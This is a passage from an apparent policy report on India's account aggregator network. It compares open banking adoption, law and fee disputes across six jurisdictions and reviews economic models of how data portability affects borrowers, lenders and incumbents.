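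Larger loans are growing from a low base. Lenders made 109,000 home loans and loans against property through the network in FY26, worth 208 billion rupees, an increase of 624% according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). These loans still made up only about 5% of the value of all lending through the network.

How a loan is sold seems to matter as much as the technology. According to Sahamati's benchmark, the leading lenders use the network for 65% to 80% of their personal loans but only 10% to 15% of their loans for two-wheelers (motorcycles and scooters), because dealers arrange those and prefer paper. However, L&T Finance, a large non-bank lender, told Sahamati that about 70% of its two-wheeler applications now arrive with data from the network, so a determined lender can change the dealers' habits. For consumer goods, the obstacle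 is that lenders usually decide from the credit bureau's record and don't ask for a bank statement.

When lenders do want a bank statement, PDFs are still the most common way to send one. One technology company that handles statements for lenders estimated that 47% now arrive as PDFs or scans, 37% through the network and 16% through net-banking logins. Before the network existed, about 60% came as PDFs and 40% through logins. These are rough figures from one company's retail business, but they suggest that the network has replaced password sharing, the riskier method, more than it has replaced PDFs.

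Bank deposits make up 97.6% of the accounts that customers have linked, though only about 70% of those that providers have enabled. Shares and other investments account for 2.3% of linked accounts, and insurance for 0.01%. Tax returns round to zero, although NITI Aayog had hoped shopkeepers would use them to borrow. Of the 16 lenders in Sahamati's survey, all used deposit records to judge applicants, one used sales-tax returns and none used investments. In a related poll, 19 of 20 lenders said they would like to use the tax returns, but the version on the network lists what a business sold and leaves out what it bought, so a lender cannot work out its margins.

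Outside lending, investment advisers and stockbrokers use the network most, with 11.9% and 11.2% of consents in March 2025. Investment advisers include the companies behind many personal-finance apps, which show a customer all her accounts in one place. These apps had 59.6 million users by FY26, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026), though someone with two apps may be counted twice. Brokers used the network to verify 6.8 million derivatives-trading accounts that year, mainly because they have to check a customer's income. Insurers used the network to issue only 151,000 life policies.

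### What smartphone owners told CGAP

Sahamati's figures cover transactions, so they don't show who has never heard of the network. CGAP has tried to find out by surveying smartphone owners twice. It interviewed about 2,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024, and then, in partnership with Sahamati, 1,860 people in person between September and November 2024 (CGAP 2025). Both samples leave out people without smartphones, who are likely to be poorer and less likely to use the network. About 74% of Indian households had access to a smartphone at the time of the earlier survey.

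| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of account aggregators | 12% | 30% |
| Had applied for a loan in the past 18 months | 21% | 20% |
| Of loan applicants, recalled an offer to use the network | 29% | 38% |
| Of loan applicants, recalled using it | 10% | 21% |
| Used it for a loan, as a share of everyone surveyed | 2% | 3% |
| Would share data this way for a better loan, or consider it | 33% | 71% |

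The awareness figure for 2024 leaves out people who had already used the network for a loan, so it slightly understates the rise. The figures on use come from very few people. About 372 of the 1,860 respondents (20%) had applied for a loan, and about 78 of those (21%) had used the network. That would be 4% of the sample, but CGAP reports 3%, and rounding does not fully explain the difference. Even in groups of this size, chance would not easily produce a rise from 10% to 21%. But both surveys rely on memory, and people who approved a request inside a lender's app may not recall the aggregator.

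Awareness of the network was uneven. In 2024, 35% of men and 25% of women had heard of it, and the gap had widened from 3 percentage points a year earlier. Among people who had finished upper secondary school, 35% knew of it, compared with 18% of those who had not. Salaried employees were the most aware and unemployed people the least. Natarajan adds that the consent screens are largely in English and intimidate new users, which would be a barrier for the groups least aware of the network.

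People who shared their statements with a lender mostly wanted a larger loan or a lower interest rate, but for a fifth of them sharing was a condition of getting the loan. Of those who chose the network for a loan, 85% called the experience good or very good. In the 2023 survey, 73% of people unwilling to use the network were uncomfortable with its third-party intermediary, which the designers had added to protect the customer. A year later, the main reasons for unwillingness were that people did not understand the process or knew nobody who had used it.

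More than 25% of respondents in 2024 said they had used a consent-based process to share data with a personal-finance app, which looks too high. A quarter of India's smartphone owners is well over 100 million people, about twice as many as Sahamati counted as users of such apps more than a year later. Respondents may have been thinking of other permissions, such as letting an app read their text messages.

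Sahamati has also begun to publish some figures on borrowers. Among the lenders in its FY26 survey, women took out 19.8% of the loans made through the network, and new-to-credit borrowers, who have no earlier loan on record, took out 18.2%. If the 18.2% share held across all 36.8 million loans, 6.7 million of them went to new-to-credit borrowers. But Sahamati's announcement did not give the new-to-credit share of the same lenders' other loans, so the figure does not show whether the network brought in people whom lenders would otherwise have turned away.

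## Why are some countries' data-sharing systems used far more than others?

India's 338 million linked accounts are hard to judge without comparing them to other countries' totals, but each country counts something different. The UK counts connections to banks, Brazil counts consents as well as people, and South Korea counts sign-ups. Someone with three banks or three apps may appear three times in one country's total and once in another's.

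### What the figures count

Open Banking Limited, the company that sets the UK's common standards, recorded 18.81 million "user connections" in June 2026, down 4.2% from May. A connection joins one customer to one bank brand. According to Joachim's *Open banking in 2025*, the company cannot recognise the same person at two brands, so someone who links accounts at Barclays and NatWest counts twice. The figures also cover only the nine largest banking groups, so a person who uses only a newer bank isn't counted. The first error overstates the number of users and the second understates it, both by unknown amounts.

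Finance Connect's *FCA announces open finance SME push* reports "approximately 17 million users", or nearly one UK adult in three, but this figure probably counts connections as people. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* criticises Open Banking Limited itself for calling connections "users".

The UK total also includes people who have never shared a bank statement. *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025) reports 13.3 million active users in March 2025. The paper summarises consultants' research and was published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the system. It counts as active anyone who used a data connection or made at least one payment that month, so paying a single bill through an open banking link was enough.

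Request counts are a poor guide to use in the UK, as they are in India. UK banks answered 2.81 billion requests from other companies' software in June 2026, about 150 for each connection, and most of these were probably apps refreshing balances.

Brazil is one of the few countries where the number of consents can be converted into a number of people. The Brazilian news site sb24horas reported in early 2026 that about 30 million people held about 100 million active consents, or a little over three each. This casts doubt on a popular comparison in which the consultancy EY (2025) counted more than 55 million "connected users" in Brazil, nearly four times the UK's 14.6 million consents. If EY's figure was really a count of consents, it represented perhaps 17 million people. In that case, the UK may well have been ahead per head, since Brazil has about three times as many adults.

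South Korea's user count is the largest and needs the most careful interpretation. Its system, MyData, lets an approved app gather a person's records from banks, insurers and other financial companies. Asia Economy's *"My Assets at a Glance" MyData 2.0 Service Launches* reported 165.31 million users by mid-2025, in a country of about 52 million people, and an average of 3.5 services for each eligible person aged 14 or over. Dividing the total by the average gives 47 million people, which is roughly everyone eligible. The average is therefore probably total sign-ups divided by the eligible population, which doesn't show how many people have signed up.

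Kakao Pay, a payments app, had 20 million MyData subscribers about three years after it started the service, equal to three in five people aged 19 to 64, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Pay Surpasses 20 Million Domestic MyData Subscribers for the First Time*. But people can easily subscribe once and forget about it. Only about three in ten subscribers were active in a 2022 survey by a research institute of the Hana financial group, described in Asia Economy's *One Year Since Launch, Successful Growth*. If the same share of Kakao Pay's subscribers were active, it would have about 6 million active users.

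Australia's count is narrow in a different way, because it covers only the country's official scheme, the Consumer Data Right. Open Banking Expo's *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* gives 1.2 million active users, which excludes Australians who upload statements or give an app their banking password. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million people had let another company access their account data, including people who had shared passwords.

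| System | Count | Unit | Rough share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 165.3 million (mid-2025) | Sign-ups, with repeats | Unknown, but one app claims 3 in 5 people aged 19 to 64 |
| United States | At least 100 million (2023 estimate) | People who ever gave access, by any method | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 18.8 million (June 2026) | Connections to the nine largest banking groups | 34% if each were a different adult |
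| Brazil | About 30 million (early 2026) | People with a linked account | 19% |
| Australia | 1.2 million (by May 2026) | Active users of the official scheme | 5% to 6% |

Murray and Buckenham say only this much about the European Union: the UK has a higher adoption rate than many comparable European markets. Better counting could change the order of the upper rows, but no plausible correction would raise Australia to Brazil's level.

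### Where the law stands

Five of the six systems rest on a legal duty that is in force. UK law requires banks to give authorised firms free access to payment accounts, and an order from the CMA, the competition regulator, requires the nine largest banks to follow common standards. That access may not stay free. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, the UK Treasury asked when banks should be able to charge for it. One reason for considering charges, according to Murray and Buckenham, is that many banks earn nothing directly from open banking and treat it as a regulatory chore.

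The Treasury's plan would let the FCA cap prices in commercial schemes, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*. The FCA said it would consult on its own long-term rules before the end of 2026. Extending the system to pensions, insurance and mortgages will take longer. The FCA expects to work on the legal options with the Treasury in the second half of 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA sets out its vision for open finance*.

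The EU's data-sharing duty comes from its second payment services directive, and the UK's rules began as the British version of the same law. The directive left the technical details to the market, and national versions diverged, so a company serving customers in several countries has to deal with many different bank connections. In July 2026 Linklaters described the EU as "poised to finalise" a replacement for the directive.

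Brazil's central bank, the Banco Central do Brasil, and the National Monetary Council created Open Finance in May 2020 with *Resolução Conjunta nº 1, de 4 de maio de 2020* (2020), which remains in force as amended. The central bank keeps adding to the system, and its April 2026 manual, *Instrução Normativa BCB nº 724, de 16 de abril de 2026* (2026), specifies which records institutions must exchange and which kinds of payment they must support. Customers can now also use Open Finance to move a loan to a cheaper bank, which could save them a lot of money because unsecured loans in Brazil cost from 4% to 20% a month.

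Australia's scheme covered banks from 2020 and energy companies from 2022, then stalled for about two years while the government tried to make it simpler and cheaper to run. Mallesons' *Loan behold* reports that at least 35 non-bank lenders are now joining. The largest of them were starting to share customers' data in the week of 10 November, according to the scheme's website (Consumer Data Right, 2026).

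South Korea's MyData has operated since January 2022 under the country's credit information law. In August 2026 its regulator discussed adding AI agents that act for users and expanding the range of data that apps may use. The regulator plans to seek changes to the law, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on AI-driven financial MyData services* (2026).

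### The American dispute over fees

The US has a data-sharing law but no working rule to implement it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began writing a rule in 2016 and finished in October 2024. It would require banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, to send 24 months of transactions to any authorised company a customer chose, without charging for access. The largest were due to comply on 1 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*.

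Banks challenged the CFPB's open banking rule in court, and the agency's new leadership declined to defend it, so a trade group of financial technology companies defended it instead. JPMorgan Chase and other banks then began charging for data access. At that point the CFPB's acting director, Russ Vought, started on a replacement, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. The agency reopened the main questions in an August 2025 notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), and a federal court barred it from enforcing the old rule in the meantime. The April deadline therefore passed without effect, and Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

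The CFPB sent its new open-banking proposal to the White House for review in early August 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Nobody outside government had seen the text yet. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the agency was considering a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of requests free and could charge for the rest. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the fee.

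The arguments for and against letting banks charge for data access are both reasonable. Banks pay to build and protect the connections, while other companies make money from the data. Murray and Buckenham accept that charging corrects this imbalance, but warn that it can keep small companies out and raise prices for their customers. When the buyer is a competitor, a bank has another reason to set a high price, because it weakens a rival as well as earning money.

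The size of the fee and who sets it therefore matter more than whether a fee exists. India's new fee has published terms and is the same for every lender. JPMorgan has negotiated its own agreements with data aggregators, the American companies that connect apps to banks, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. Unlike India's aggregators, these companies can read the data they carry.

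### A right that covers everything and does little

Europeans also have a much broader right under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since 2018, it has entitled people to get a copy of personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and to have it sent straight to another company "where technically feasible". The right covers music services and supermarkets as well as banks, as long as the company processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract.

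In practice the right is slow to use, because a company usually has a month to reply. The company can also choose the format, and no other company has to accept the file. Murray and Buckenham make a similar criticism, that the right exists in law but lacks real-time access and technical standards. A lender could not design a loan application around a file that might take four weeks to arrive and be in a format its software cannot read.

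The GDPR does not require companies to publish how many people use its Article 20 right to data portability, so the evidence of low use is indirect. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis et al., 2021), which examined 182 services, provides the most useful evidence. It found no working infrastructure for sending data directly from one service to another, so a person would have to download a file from one and upload it to the other. The most popular services offered fuller exports and more ways to import data than less popular ones. That is the opposite of what one would expect if big companies were simply obstructing the right. It seems more likely that they lose little by exporting files that hardly anyone else can use.

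### Five design choices

The table compares the systems on five choices. The South Korea entry covers MyData, and the EU entry covers the payment rules rather than Article 20.

| | Who must share | Who may receive | Who pays | May the company that fetches the data keep it? | Payments included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Banks, insurers, securities firms and others | Firms the regulator approves | Apps, for the cost of scheduled transfers | Yes, to provide its service | Separate system, since 2019 |
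| United States | Nobody in practice | Any firm that can get a contract | Whatever the parties negotiate | Depends on the contract | Only through shared account numbers |
| United Kingdom | Providers of payment accounts | Authorised firms | Banks, since access is free | Yes, to provide its service | Yes |
| Brazil | The largest institutions, plus others that want to receive data | Participating institutions | Institutions, with basic requests free | Yes, for the agreed purpose and period | Yes |
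| Australia | Banks, energy companies and, now, larger non-bank lenders | Accredited firms | Data holders, for core data | Yes, while the consent lasts | Not yet, though the law now allows for it |
| European Union | Providers of payment accounts | Licensed firms | Banks, since access is free | Yes, to provide its service | Yes |

A legal duty to share does not by itself bring in users. Australia has had one since 2020 and has the fewest users for its size, while the US grew to 100 million users without one. Murray and Buckenham credit the private contracts used in the US with speeding up adoption, but say the contracts also produced near-monopolies, opaque prices and data of uneven quality.

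Free access does not explain why some systems are used far more than others, since the UK's heavily used system and Australia's lightly used one both offer it. The US experience does not show that fees are harmless, because American banks began charging only recently, after most of the growth in use.

Requiring data recipients to hold licences seems compatible with heavy use, at least if licences are easy to get. South Korea required only 500 million won in capital (roughly 400,000 dollars at the time) and had approved 56 companies by April 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Data Brokerage and Trading Alone Will Not Qualify for MyData Business Approval*. It probably helped even more that some of the approved companies ran apps that people already had on their phones. Kakao Pay could offer MyData to its existing customers, whereas a new company would have had to find customers first.

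All six systems let the company that fetches the data read it and, usually, keep it for a while, so this choice cannot explain the differences between them. India's system differs from these because its aggregators are data-blind, meaning they cannot read the data they transfer. Many millions of people elsewhere have joined systems without that protection, but this is little evidence of whether they understood the difference.

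Whether a system includes payments best matches the differences in use between countries. The UK and Brazil include them, and South Korea had a separate open banking service for them before MyData began. Kim's *72% of Economically Active Population Use Open Banking* reports that 72% of the economically active population used that service within about a year of its full launch, and that it had nearly 41 million cumulative sign-ups, counting repeats. Australia leaves payments out and ranks last in use. People pay for things every week but apply for a loan perhaps once in several years, so a payment feature gives them more reasons to connect an account.

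Part of this pattern, however, comes from how users are counted, because a system that includes payments also counts people who only make payments. In the UK, about four in five requests in 2025 were still for data, although payment requests were growing more than twice as fast. The EU also doesn't fit the pattern, since its system includes payments but many of its countries still trail the UK. The UK and the EU started from nearly the same law, and the clearest difference is that the UK ordered its largest banks to build to a single standard. That makes them the most informative pair among the six, though they differ in plenty of other ways.

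The difficulty of giving consent may matter as much as any factor in the table. The Australian government blamed a "complex and confusing" process for frequent drop-outs, and in 2024 it let companies combine several consents into one action, according to FST Media's *Govt hopes to spur lacklustre CDR uptake with rule changes*.

The other factor is what people get in return. Koreans can ask a bank to cut the rate on an existing loan, and since February 2026 a MyData app can keep filing these requests for them after a single consent. Requests rose from 1.513 million in the second half of 2025 to 2.679 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial News (2026). A system can grow without such a reward, at least for a time, as Brazil's has. Customers there find it convenient but say lower rates and discounts are still missing, according to Capgemini's *Open Finance Maturity Index in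 Brazil* (2026).

Six cases are too few to show which of the five design choices causes heavy use. Even with only two options per choice, there would be 32 possible designs. Only a handful have been tried, in countries that also differ in wealth, banking habits and how long their systems have run. A change within one country is better evidence because most of those differences stay fixed. The clearest example here is Korea, where requests for rate cuts jumped soon after apps began filing them automatically. But the jump shows only that people will let an app ask for a lower rate, not how many got one.

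## What does economic theory predict when customers can carry their data to a rival?

Whether a borrower who shares her records gets a cheaper loan depends on how lenders use the records and what they infer about people who don't share. A small example shows most of these effects.

Suppose the shop assistant is one of 100 people who each want to borrow 10,000 rupees for a year. Eighty will repay and 20 will default, and lenders recover nothing from a defaulter. All 100 keep their accounts at the same bank. It can tell from their statements who will repay, but a rival lender cannot. For simplicity, assume lenders pay nothing for the money they lend, so a lender breaks even when it gets back what it lent.

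If the rival lends to everyone, it pays out 1 million rupees and collects from 80 people. To break even, it needs a rate r at which 80 × 10,000 × (1 + r) = 1,000,000, which is 25%. But the bank knows that the shop assistant will repay, so it can offer her 24% and still make 2,400 rupees. It does the same for the other 79 good borrowers and offers the 20 bad ones nothing. Only those 20 take the rival's loans, and the rival loses 200,000 rupees. Charging more does not help, because the bank can undercut any rate. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a lender that knows less than its competitor ends up with the worse customers.

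If the rival never made offers, the bank could charge the legal maximum, and the rival could then profit by bidding occasionally. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) derives the resulting equilibrium. With a legal cap of 36%, its formulas imply that the rival makes offers about 31% of the time, at rates the bank cannot predict, and just breaks even. Good borrowers pay about 33% on average. The bank's expected profit is 200,000 rupees, exactly what the defaulters would cost a lender that could not recognise them.

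If both lenders can read all 100 statements, they both recognise the 80 good borrowers and compete for them until the rate is close to cost. The 20 bad borrowers lose the 31% chance they had of getting a loan from the rival.

### What refusing gives away

Now suppose sharing is voluntary. Fifty good borrowers share, and 30 refuse because they dislike the idea or don't understand the consent screen. The 20 bad borrowers refuse too. An outside lender that lends to the 50 people who refused must recover all 50 loans from the 30 who repay, so it has to charge 67% interest.

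| Good borrowers who refuse | Break-even rate for an outside lender to everyone who refuses |
|---|---|
| 80 | 25% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 10 | 200% |

With interest rates capped at 36%, the rival stops lending to people who refuse to share their data once fewer than 56 of them are good borrowers. The 30 good borrowers who still refuse can then borrow only from their own bank, which can charge them the full 36%. They paid about 33% before anyone could share, so they are worse off because 50 others shared. Each good borrower who shares also makes refusing more expensive for the rest, which pushes more of them to share, a process economists call unravelling.

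For this to happen, lenders have to notice a refusal and have reason to draw conclusions from it. In India, most of the smartphone owners CGAP surveyed had never heard of account aggregators, and borrowers can still upload a PDF, so a lender learns little about a borrower's finances from her not using the network. Lenders could infer more as sharing became normal.

### When the rival reads the data better

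The example assumes that a shared statement is equally useful to both lenders. The model by He and colleagues drops this assumption. A traditional bank and a fintech (a lender built around software and data) each test every applicant. Good borrowers always pass, while bad borrowers fail with a probability that depends on the lender's screening ability. The bank screens better at first because it has the data. Once the data is shared, the fintech overtakes the bank because it also has better software and perhaps data of its own.

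The model's main result is that the better lender's expected profit on each rupee applied for is

(x₁ − x₂) × d

where x₁ is the better lender's chance of catching a bad borrower, x₂ is the weaker lender's chance, and d is the share of applicants who are bad. The weaker lender earns nothing on average. Its problem is the winner's curse: when it wins a customer, one possible reason is that its competitor saw something wrong with her. The further behind it is, the more often it declines to bid, even for people who passed its own test, and the more the leader can charge.

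The table applies their formulas to the 80 good and 20 bad borrowers, with everyone's data shared and the same 36% cap. The bank catches 40% of bad borrowers throughout. The fintech's 35% and 80% figures come from one of He and colleagues' numerical examples, and the 45% illustrates a smaller improvement.

| | Before sharing | After sharing, fintech slightly ahead | After sharing, fintech far ahead |
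|---|---|---|---|
| Bad borrowers the fintech catches | 35% | 45% | 80% |
| Average rate for a good borrower | 21.1% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Chance that a bad borrower gets a loan | 80% | 75% | 51% |
| Leader's profit per 100 rupees applied for | 1 rupee | 1 rupee | 8 rupees |

Sharing helps good borrowers if it makes both lenders better at screening and brings their abilities close together. With these numbers, once the fintech catches more than about 58% of bad borrowers, good borrowers pay more than they did before sharing, even though screening has improved, because the leading lender keeps the gain.

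He and colleagues show that consent only partly protects borrowers from this. Good borrowers share because lenders think worse of people who refuse, and some bad borrowers share to hide among them. In some cases all borrowers end up worse off than before the system existed, including those who chose to share. This can happen only where compulsory sharing would also have hurt all borrowers, so consent rules out some of the bad outcomes. The risk is greatest where few people mind sharing, and He and colleagues suspect it is higher for small-business loans than for consumer loans.

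The problem disappears if a second fintech of similar ability competes with the first, but it would remain if one giant technology company faced a few small start-ups. It gets worse when some borrowers prefer fintech loans. Sharing data can also harm borrowers even if the data reveals nothing about their risk. For example, if a bank statement shows that a person needs money too urgently to wait for a bank loan, the fintech can charge her more.

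He and colleagues also consider a bank that can choose whether to sell its data. The bank would sell only when the sale widened the gap between lenders, because only then is there extra profit to extract, and in those cases borrowers can lose. This is a reason to worry about American banks negotiating their own terms for access. In India, a bank that joins the network as a data user must supply its own deposit records on published terms, so it cannot share them only when doing so suits it.

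It is unclear whether India is close to the harmful case. The reciprocity rule pushes it in that direction, because the rule can favour non-bank lenders over banks. But more than a third of lending consents go to lenders outside the top five, which suggests several strong data users rather than one. Consents do not measure skill, so one of the five could still be far better than the others at judging borrowers.

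In a newer model by Dosis and Lashkar (2025), banks respond to better-informed rivals by offering more attractive loans that require collateral. The cost of pledging collateral can outweigh the benefit of better information, in which case open banking can reduce total welfare and even harm the fintechs it was supposed to help. The model applies only when borrowers have something to pledge. Most loans through the Indian network are unsecured, so the model suits home loans and larger business loans better.

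### How much people value privacy

The main model in He and colleagues' paper has a fixed number of lenders. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) lets new lenders enter if they can cover a fixed cost. In this model, a customer's own bank always knows how costly she is to serve, and other firms know only if she shares her data. Customers also differ in how much they dislike sharing. The economists chose some of the model's numbers to match survey data on take-up of open banking in the UK and the growth in fintech investment after governments adopted it. They took others from research on American mortgages and financial advice.

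The results depend on what firms use the data for. With financial advice, everybody gains. An adviser uses the data to tailor the product, so customers with unusual needs have a reason to reveal them. People who don't share their data still benefit from more competition.

In the mortgage market, about 60% of the borrowers who are cheapest to serve share their data, and almost none of the medium- and high-cost ones do. Those who share get lower rates and borrow more. Outside lenders charge the others slightly more, because they now take refusal as a sign that a borrower may cost more to serve. Babina and colleagues still find that all groups gain when people are as concerned about privacy as they are in the UK. So many people then refuse for reasons unrelated to their finances that refusing reveals little, and the arrival of new lenders more than makes up for the higher rates.

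If concern about privacy falls below about 85% of the UK level, some borrowers become worse off. At 75%, the costliest borrowers get less credit than they would if nobody could share data. This happens because when fewer people refuse to share on principle, refusing becomes a stronger sign that a borrower has something to hide.

The prediction depends mainly on how much borrowers gain from having more lenders. In this model each customer has personal tastes, so an extra lender is worth something to her even if it charges the same rate. That seems reasonable for a mortgage, where service and loan terms vary. It is harder to believe for someone who wants a small loan and will take it from whoever approves her first, which may describe much of the lending on the Indian network. Changing attitudes there may also hurt people who refuse to share their data, since CGAP found smartphone owners becoming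 much more willing to share data for a better loan. For the many millions of Indians who use the network for personal-finance apps, the model's more favorable result about advice is the relevant one.

### One lender, many payment companies

*When FinTech Competes for Payment Flows* (Parlour, Rajan and Zhu, 2021) studies the reverse case, in which records move from a bank's challengers to the bank. In the model, the bank is the only lender but competes with technology companies to process payments. Payments reveal who is likely to repay, so the bank loses that information when a customer switches to a payment app.

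A bank offers every borrower a choice of two loans, one designed for safe borrowers and one for risky ones. It has to let safe borrowers gain something from their loan, or they would take the one meant for risky borrowers. Suppose customers then get the right to send the bank their payment history. Risky borrowers gain nothing from their loan whether or not they share, so a token reward persuades them to do so. The bank can then infer that anyone who refuses is safe, and offer them a loan that leaves them no gain. Safe borrowers therefore share too, and the bank gets everyone's history for almost nothing.

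When there is only one lender, refusing to share data makes a good borrower look good, whereas in the worked example it made her look bad. Looking good hurts her just as much because no other lender is bidding for her. People can therefore feel pushed to share whether a market has many lenders or one, but for opposite reasons.

Parlour and colleagues compare free portability with letting the payment companies sell the payment histories to the bank. Competition forces the payment companies to pass the money on as cheaper payments, and the bank then has to cut its own charges to keep customers. If safe and risky customers are equally attached to the bank, the loans are the same in both cases and every customer prefers the sale. This is because a payment company in effect bargains for a large group of people, while a person who carries her own data bargains alone.

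The assumption of a single lender fits poorly with a network of more than 1,200 data users, though it may fit a borrower whom only one of them would consider. The customer's payments must also bypass the bank, but if an app only starts a transfer between two bank accounts, the bank still sees it. The money from a data sale must also reach customers. India's new fee goes partly to the bank that sends the records, so account holders benefit only if banks compete for their deposits.

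### When portability strengthens the incumbent

All these models treat the customer's records as given. In Lam and Liu's *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* (2019), people instead decide how much data to create. An established company serves everyone in the first period, and a new one may enter in the second. Customers who switch can take their raw data, such as photos or search history, but not what the company has inferred from it, such as recommendations, because the EU's portability right excludes inferences.

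To win customers, the newcomer has to offer a basic service that is better by at least

(1 − λ + v) × q

where q is the amount of data each customer gave the established company, λ is the portion she can take with her, and v is the value of that company's analysis per unit of data. A higher λ lowers the hurdle directly. But people who know they can take their data with them have less to lose by providing it, so q goes up, and with it the value of the analysis they would leave behind.

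In the simplest case, where customers are almost certain they will switch, q is proportional to 1 + λ. Without any analysis (v = 0), moving from no portability to full portability lowers the hurdle from 1 to 0. With very valuable analysis (v = 4), the same move raises it from 5 to 8. Portability raises the hurdle at every step only if v is above 2, meaning that the analysis adds more per unit of data than the basic service does over both periods.

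The effect is more likely when the company's analysis draws on everyone's data. Oddly, it is also more likely when the newcomer is more innovative, because customers then expect to leave, and portability does more to make them willing to share their data. The effect disappears if people never think about switching when they hand over data. Customers still gain overall in the two-period model because they enjoy the better service. Lam and Liu worry about the longer run, in which each generation's data makes entry harder for the next newcomer.

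This model fits bank records poorly. The shop assistant's salary and rent appear on her bank statement whether or not she can share it. A shopkeeper has more choice over what is recorded, and might take more payments digitally because the records could later help secure a loan. The model is a closer fit for an AI assistant that improves as its user tells it more, if the user can export her conversations but not what the AI has learned from them.

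### Too little sharing or too much

In the lending models, lenders use data to sort people. A lender that can identify the 20 defaulters helps the other 80 borrowers at the defaulters' expense. Jones and Tonetti treat data as something that improves products, so their argument for consumer ownership is more optimistic. In their model, the outcome is close to the best possible one when consumers own their data.

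VoxEU's *Consumers should own their data*, a summary of the same work, adds another case besides ownership by firms or consumers, in which a government worried about privacy bans firms from selling data to each other. The ban is the worst response to hoarding, since it makes every firm rely on its own customers' records.

The theory's conclusion carries over to consent-managed sharing only if the same records improve many firms' products at once and the firms have permission to reuse them. A consent artefact creates nearly the opposite conditions, so the theory is a better guide to pooled medical images than to data shared for a loan application.

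*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) raises the opposite worry, that people will share too much. When one person shares data with a platform, she also reveals something about people like her. For example, a lender that has studied the statements of thousands of shop assistants in one city can already guess a good deal about one who refuses to share hers. Refusing therefore protects her less, and she will accept less for her data. Others reason the same way, so people keep sharing even as the price of data falls. Competition between platforms does not correct this and can make it worse, and under some conditions people would be better off if the data market closed.

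In this mechanism, lenders learn about a person from what other people shared, so she loses privacy even if nobody ever asks her for anything. In the worked example, they learned from the act of refusing. The two theories also disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how much one more person's data improves a product compared with how much it exposes people who did not share, a question that evidence could settle.

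This effect occurs in a lending market only if firms keep enough statements to learn general patterns, or at least keep a model that has learned them. Indian borrowers are not paid for their data, so a low value for that data would show up as people agreeing to requests with little thought. Acemoglu and colleagues propose mediated sharing as a remedy. An Indian account aggregator mediates in a narrower sense, because it cannot read the files and so cannot limit what they reveal about other people.

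### Predictions that data could check

Each model would look wrong if certain things turned out to be true.

| Prediction | Model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer borrowers share more often than riskier ones with the same credit score | He and colleagues; Babina and colleagues | People who refuse default no more often than people who share |
| As more people share, those who refuse pay more than similar people did before | He and colleagues | Their rates stay flat or fall |
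| Good borrowers pay more where one data user's profit margin pulls ahead of the rest | He and colleagues | Margins widen but good borrowers' rates fall |
| More lenders enter, especially where people are willing to share | Babina and colleagues | Entry is no higher than in countries without sharing |
| Banks ask for more collateral | Dosis and Lashkar | Collateral stays the same or falls |
| People give established firms more data once they can take it elsewhere | Lam and Liu | The amount does not change |
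| Payment services cost customers more where data moves free than where companies sell it | Parlour and colleagues | Prices are the same under both |

The average interest rate is a poor measure of how data sharing affects borrowers. In Babina and colleagues' mortgage calculations, the average barely moves because lower rates for some borrowers offset higher rates for others. Comparing people who share their data with people who refuse is also misleading, because if safer borrowers choose to share, they will pay less even if sharing itself has no effect on what lenders charge.

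A cleaner test needs a rule that lets some people share and excludes others for reasons unrelated to risk. The UK created one by accident when it limited a data-sharing scheme for businesses to firms with annual sales below £25 million, which meant researchers could compare firms on either side of the line. The penalty for refusing to share is harder to test, because an aggregator knows when someone declines a request but not what interest rate she went on to pay. Researchers would need the lenders' loan files.

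## Does the evidence show incumbents losing their data advantage?

Researchers have tested some of these predictions, though seldom as the models state them. Most studies measure one of three outcomes: whether new firms enter, whether people and businesses borrow more, or whether incumbents lose market share. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose banks make 95 of the 100 loans in a town, and a year after data sharing starts, they make 190 and new lenders make 10. The new lenders have doubled their business and the town borrows twice as much, but the banks still have 95% of the market.

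A bank can also lose its data advantage but keep its customers, because it has cheap deposits to lend and a well-known name. Or it can lose customers to a better app that uses no bank data. The most useful studies are therefore those that can trace an effect to the data itself.

### What the records add

Sharing matters only if a lender can learn something from the records that it could not learn from a credit bureau. Rishabh, in *Beyond the Bureau*, tests this with loans to small businesses in India. Some of the loans came from a traditional bank, while a fintech company held the same businesses' electronic payment histories. Rishabh trained a random forest, a common machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict which borrowers would fall behind, and compared its accuracy with and without the payment histories.

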